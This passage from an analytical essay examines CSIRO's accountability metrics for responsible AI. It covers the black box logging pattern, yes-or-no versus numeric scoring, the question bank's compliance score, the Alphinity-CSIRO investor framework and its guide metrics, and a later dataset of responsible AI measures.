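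If the answer is no, the organisation can use the black box pattern, which Lu and colleagues modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. The black box continuously records sensor data, the system's internal state and decisions, the behaviour of the system and its operator, and the effects, all with times and locations. Investigators can then work out why an accident or near miss happened. The difficulties are deciding what to record and where to store it. The known use is RoBoTIPS, a project that was still developing a black box for social robots.

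The 2023 chatbot paper, which Lu and colleagues wrote with co-authors at the Australian bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian, recommends the black box for monitoring a financial chatbot. The risks it lists at that stage include unethical questions from users and unethical responses from the chatbot. The black box's sensor data and locations are relevant to a car or a robot but of little use for a chatbot, so developers would have to adapt the pattern. The metric on system logging has a more suitable list of what to record.

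The pattern still has one advantage over the metric because it covers the effects of a decision. In the bank example, a log that met the metric would show what the chatbot told the customer. A record of effects would also show that she then repaid her mortgage, which she would need to prove to claim her money back.

Once the logging is in place, the organisation uses the metric to confirm this and keeps the logs as evidence. The metric is close to the original question, since both can be answered yes or no, but it also describes what the log should contain. A company that logged only crashes might answer yes to the question in good faith, but it would learn from the metric's considerations that it should also keep the conversations.

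## From yes-or-no checks to numbers

A bank that keeps every chatbot conversation for seven years and a bank that deletes them after a week can both answer yes to the metric on system logging. Xia and colleagues write that their metrics are mostly binary and may miss some of the complexity of AI systems, and they propose scoring methods that would reflect how good and how effective a practice is. The catalogue has no such method. Five of its six authors later worked on a framework for investors that uses scores, and the 2024 version of the question bank also has a scoring method.

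The considerations under each metric help a little, but Xia and colleagues give no rule for turning them into a yes or no. If a company has channels for reporting incidents and a procedure for handling them, but its developers never hear about the incidents, two assessors might give different answers.

### Whether the checks count as measurement

The catalogue takes its layout from a textbook on software measurement, which raises the question of whether it measures anything. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) follows the statistician David Hand in defining measurement as assigning a number to a single aspect of an object. A yes-or-no check can meet this definition. If a company gets a 1 for having a governance committee and a 0 for not having one, the number records one aspect of the company, though very coarsely.

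The resource metrics do not meet the definition, and a product metric such as an audit report meets it only if someone grades it. Some of the process metrics also cover several aspects. The logging metric, for example, covers everything from user queries to the vulnerabilities of AI components, so a yes could mean many different things.

Another question is construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that common fairness metrics often lead to confusion between fairness itself and one particular way of calculating it. The catalogue could lead to a similar confusion between accountability and the paperwork that usually goes with it. The metrics still need empirical validation, and one way to do this would be to test whether companies with more of the eleven practices also trace faults faster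 or correct more of their wrong decisions.

Rismani and colleagues borrow a scheme from safety engineering that shows what a fuller metric would need: an observable attribute, a criterion for acceptable values, a hazard that arises when the attribute falls outside the criterion, and a harm that may follow. For the bank's chatbot, the attribute could be the share of conversations that staff can retrieve after a year, and the criterion could be 99%. The hazard is that the bank can't trace a wrong answer, and the harm is that a customer can't prove what the chatbot told her. The catalogue's logging metric identifies the practice but has no criterion, and readers must work out the hazard and the harm themselves.

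Even so, there are good reasons to start with simple checks. They take little effort, and two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a committee exists than on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 5. Many numbers also can't be calculated until the practice they measure is in place. For example, a company with no incident records cannot calculate how long it takes to resolve an incident.

A yes-or-no question is also most informative when many companies would have to answer no, as was still the case when the catalogue came out. In 2023 the investment manager Alphinity and CSIRO interviewed 28 listed companies about their use of AI. Their report, *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), found that 40% of them had an internal policy on responsible AI and 10% had published one. The true figures for listed companies may well be lower, because about a third of the invited companies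 declined to take part, some because they had done little with AI. As more companies adopt a policy, asking whether they have one will reveal less about how they differ. Alphinity and CSIRO also repeatedly found companies that had a framework for responsible AI but little evidence of putting it into practice.

### The compliance score in the question bank

The 2024 version of the question bank turns yes-or-no answers into a score. An assessor goes through 21 questions, all with the same weight, and adds up the points:

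S = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁

Here each x is 1 if the company meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The user also chooses a threshold, T. If a company scores 17 and the threshold is 15, the result is partial compliance, because the score is above the threshold but below the full 21. If the user had set the threshold at 18, the same score would have fallen below it. A company that assesses itself could choose the threshold after seeing its score.

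The printed sum has an upper limit of 10, but according to the text it should be 21. Taken literally, the formula would give a maximum score of 10, so no company could reach a threshold of 15. This is probably a mistake, and the wrong limit may have come from the investor framework, which has a very similar formula for its ten governance indicators.

Equal weights hide which requirements a company has failed. Suppose two lenders each score 17. The first has some out-of-date training records and three other minor gaps in its documents. The second has no logs, no named person responsible for its model, no human review of rejected applications and no channel for complaints. A rejected applicant would be much worse off with the second lender.

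Different weights would give the two lenders different scores, but someone would have to justify the weights, and there is little evidence on how much each practice reduces harm. It would be simpler to make a few requirements compulsory, so that a company could not make up for missing logs with points from elsewhere. The question bank's developers say that answers should come with evidence, describe the combined answers to detailed questions as a crude metric for the broader ones, and note that measurement was not their main concern.

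### The prototypes and the trustmark

In March 2024, CSIRO announced three prototypes to help businesses use AI responsibly, which it was testing with a partner company, Red Marble AI (CSIRO, 2024). The first finds the AI functions inside large business applications, since a company may not know how much AI its software contains. The second combines the question bank and the metrics catalogue to assess risks. The third is an "AI trustmark", which would let a business show its directors and customers that its AI is fair and low-risk. It would use metrics for all eight of Australia's AI ethics principles to "quantify and score AI risk".

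The announcement is unclear about how far the work had progressed. It describes the metrics catalogue first as something CSIRO had created and then as something it was creating, probably because the accountability metrics were finished and those for the other seven principles were not. It also describes the tests as under way, but then says CSIRO and Red Marble AI were still looking for businesses that would benefit from taking part.

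Accurate metrics would matter more for a trustmark than for an internal checklist. One overly generous answer does little harm when a manager is using the catalogue to find gaps, but a customer who sees a trustmark has no access to the answers and has to rely on the score, the pass mark and whoever checked the evidence. The announcement specifies none of these. The published metrics would also be a poor basis for calling a system low-risk, because a company can document a harmful system thoroughly.

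### The investor framework

The best-documented use of the catalogue so far is the framework that Alphinity and CSIRO published in April 2024. It is for investors who judge companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters as well as finances. Alphinity and CSIRO based it on the 28 interviews, desk research on another 25 companies, and CSIRO's question bank and metrics catalogue.

An investor first checks whether a company uses AI in ways that matter, consulting a list of 27 uses in nine industries. The investor then scores the company's governance out of 10, giving one point for each indicator it meets. The indicators include a director with technology experience, a public policy on responsible AI, and internal tracking of AI incidents. For companies that need closer study, a "deep dive" provides 42 sub-questions on the eight ethics principles, along with 43 "guide metrics".

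The governance score has the same weakness as the compliance score. Alphinity and CSIRO give the example of an Australian consumer company that scores 5, which counts as moderate. It gets points for board oversight, board experience, rules on sensitive uses, assigned responsibility and the integration of AI policy into other business processes. It gets none for a public policy, targets, staff awareness, incident tracking or published metrics. A company with the opposite answers would also score 5, although an investor would want to raise different matters with it.

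The deep dive scores each sub-question from 0 to 5 instead of yes or no. In *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), a company gets 0 if it provides no evidence, 1 for minimal information, 2 to 4 for a moderate amount, and 5 if investors need no more information. The investor then averages the scores for each principle. An average of at least 4.5 is strong, at least 3 is moderate, at least 1.5 is weak, and anything lower is unacceptable. Investors can use their own judgement to overrule the result.

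This scale rates how much a company discloses, not how well it behaves. A company could score 5 by publishing full and honest figures showing that it ignored most complaints, and one that handled complaints well could score 0 if it kept its figures private. Rating disclosure makes sense for investors, who can judge only what they can see, and it may encourage companies to publish more. But Xia and colleagues wanted a score for the quality and effectiveness of a practice, which this scale does not provide.

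Averages can also conceal a serious gap. Suppose a company scores 5 on whether it measures AI risks, 5 on whether it has defined AI roles, and 0 on whether it reports serious incidents to outsiders. Its accountability average is 3.3, which is moderate. In the worked example, the consumer company similarly gets an "acceptable" rating for accountability even though it doesn't mention keeping records that would make its AI systems traceable. A company without such records would fail all three of the metrics catalogue's provenance metrics, and auditors would have little to examine.

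### What the guide metrics add

The guide metrics are the closest thing in CSIRO's published work to a numerical version of the catalogue. The table gives some of the published examples, with the questions shortened.

| Principle | Question for the company | Guide metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | Has it clearly defined AI roles and responsibilities? | Percentage of AI roles and responsibilities defined |
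| Accountability | Does it report serious AI incidents to outsiders? | Number of incidents reported to them |
| Fairness | Does it guard against bias in its datasets? | Diversity of the data by gender, demographic group and region |
| Transparency | Does it tell users when they are dealing with AI? | Percentage of interactions in which it does so |
| Contestability | Does it have a process for complaints? | Number of complaints, completion rate and time to resolve them |

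The contestability metrics cover some of what the accountability catalogue leaves out, since they show whether a company closes complaints and how long it takes. They don't show how many people had a decision reversed or received compensation, so a company could do well on these metrics by rejecting every complaint within a day.

It is hard to tell how many of the guide metrics come from the catalogue. Alphinity and CSIRO credit it as a source for the deep dive as a whole, but Lee and colleagues trace the guide metrics to the interviews, the literature, the participating investors, and regulations and frameworks. The percentage of roles defined clearly extends the catalogue's metric on roles. Lee and colleagues suggest making six metrics mandatory for high-risk AI or foundation models, to help companies comply with regulation. These are energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, waste, system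 performance, model size and training time, none of which concerns accountability.

The advantage of numbers is easiest to see with two companies that give the same answers. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has defined AI roles | Yes | Yes |
| AI roles defined | 38 of 40 (95%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Tells users they are dealing with AI | Yes | Yes |
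| Interactions in which it does so | 99% | 55% |
| Has a complaints process | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints completed | 90% | 40% |
| Typical time to resolve a complaint | 6 days | 70 days |

The companies get the same result on a checklist, but the numbers show that Company B has barely begun to put its policies into practice. But a percentage depends on what a company counts. If Company B had listed only the 12 roles it had already defined, it could have reported 100%. An investor would need to know how the company chose the roles on its list, and an auditor would need to check the list against the AI systems in use.

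Incident counts are even easier to misread. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 200 customers a wrong answer that costs them money, and 20 of them report it. The next year the bank fixes some faults and adds a button for reporting mistakes. Now the chatbot misleads only 150 customers, but 60 of them report it. Reported incidents have tripled, while harmful answers have fallen by a quarter. Lee and colleagues can specify that less energy use is better, but a high incident count can mean either a dangerous system or a good reporting channel.

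The investor framework makes this worse by giving a reduction in incidents as an example of a suitable target. The easiest way for the bank to meet such a target would be to remove the button. It would be better for auditors to review a random sample of conversations and estimate how many harmful answers customers never reported. That estimate would still be possible only if the bank kept full logs, which is one of the catalogue's yes-or-no practices.

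The guide metrics do not directly determine the deep dive's scores. Lee and colleagues describe them as a reference point for investors and do not assign scores to particular values. Two investors could therefore both see that a company has defined 30% of roles and still give it different scores.

### Testing and use since 2024

Lee and colleagues report that 23 media outlets covered the investor framework within a day of its release. In the first week, more than 1,000 people downloaded the report and about 100 downloaded the toolkit, which required them to give contact details. These figures show that people were interested, but not that anyone used the framework or that its scores were accurate.

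For nearly five months while the framework was being developed, investors on the team tried out new versions in their own work and asked for changes. This is good evidence that the framework suited them, but they were judging a product they were helping to design. An independent test could have two investors score the same companies separately to see whether they agree, and then follow the companies to see whether those with high scores handle failures better. Lee and colleagues planned to survey people who had downloaded the framework, which would show how they used it but not whether the scores were right.

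CSIRO and Red Marble AI do not appear to have published their trial results, and there is no clear sign of a finished trustmark or a public catalogue for all eight principles. Companies often keep trial results private, so CSIRO may not have abandoned these projects. CSIRO (2025) was still promoting its work on responsible AI in December 2025, when it reported that more than half of Australian organisations were using AI.

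*Unravelling Responsible AI*, by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, examined twelve systematic reviews about responsible AI, including the team's pattern catalogue and its earlier study of risk assessment frameworks. The metrics catalogue is not among them, but its absence is weak evidence about its quality, because the search covered papers only up to May 2024, a month after the CAIN conference. The researchers also found a contradiction in the field, which keeps producing frameworks while calling for more practical ones.

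RAIUK questions whether organisations need new toolkits at all. It points out that such toolkits assume existing structures and incentives cannot accommodate ethical concerns about AI. The interviews by Alphinity and CSIRO give this doubt some support, suggesting that companies govern AI best through the systems and processes they already have. A company with a risk committee and a complaints department might do better to add the catalogue's checks to their work than to run a separate assessment.

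### The Responsible AI Measures Dataset

In December 2025, Rismani, Davis and colleagues published a much larger collection of measures, *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*. It contains 791 measures from 257 computing papers published between 2011 and 2023, sorted by eleven ethical principles. The principles do not include accountability, and the nearest is responsibility.

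Fairness has 367 of the measures, according to the companion analysis in *Measuring What Matters*, while seven other principles, including responsibility, share 79. Sustainability has 17 of those, which leaves about 62 for responsibility and the other five. This fits Xia and colleagues' view that researchers had neglected accountability metrics.

However, the dataset is not a fair test of the catalogue. Rismani and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, and their database search ended in August 2023, three months before the catalogue appeared. They also classified measures by the part of the AI system concerned, such as the data, the model, the output or the user's interaction with it. An organisation's contracts, committees and complaint records do not fit easily into any of these, so the dataset would probably have included few of the catalogue's metrics even if the search had run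 later.

The dataset also shows that expressing a measure as a number does not make it valid. Rismani and colleagues analysed the 791 measures and found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model, to a harm that users experienced. Only 213 of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers those 213 came from discussed what the threshold should be.

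Most of the measures that have a criterion concern fairness. One rule of thumb is that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. The published accountability metrics in the investor framework have no comparable threshold, so an investor who learns that a company has defined 80% of its AI roles must still decide whether that is enough.
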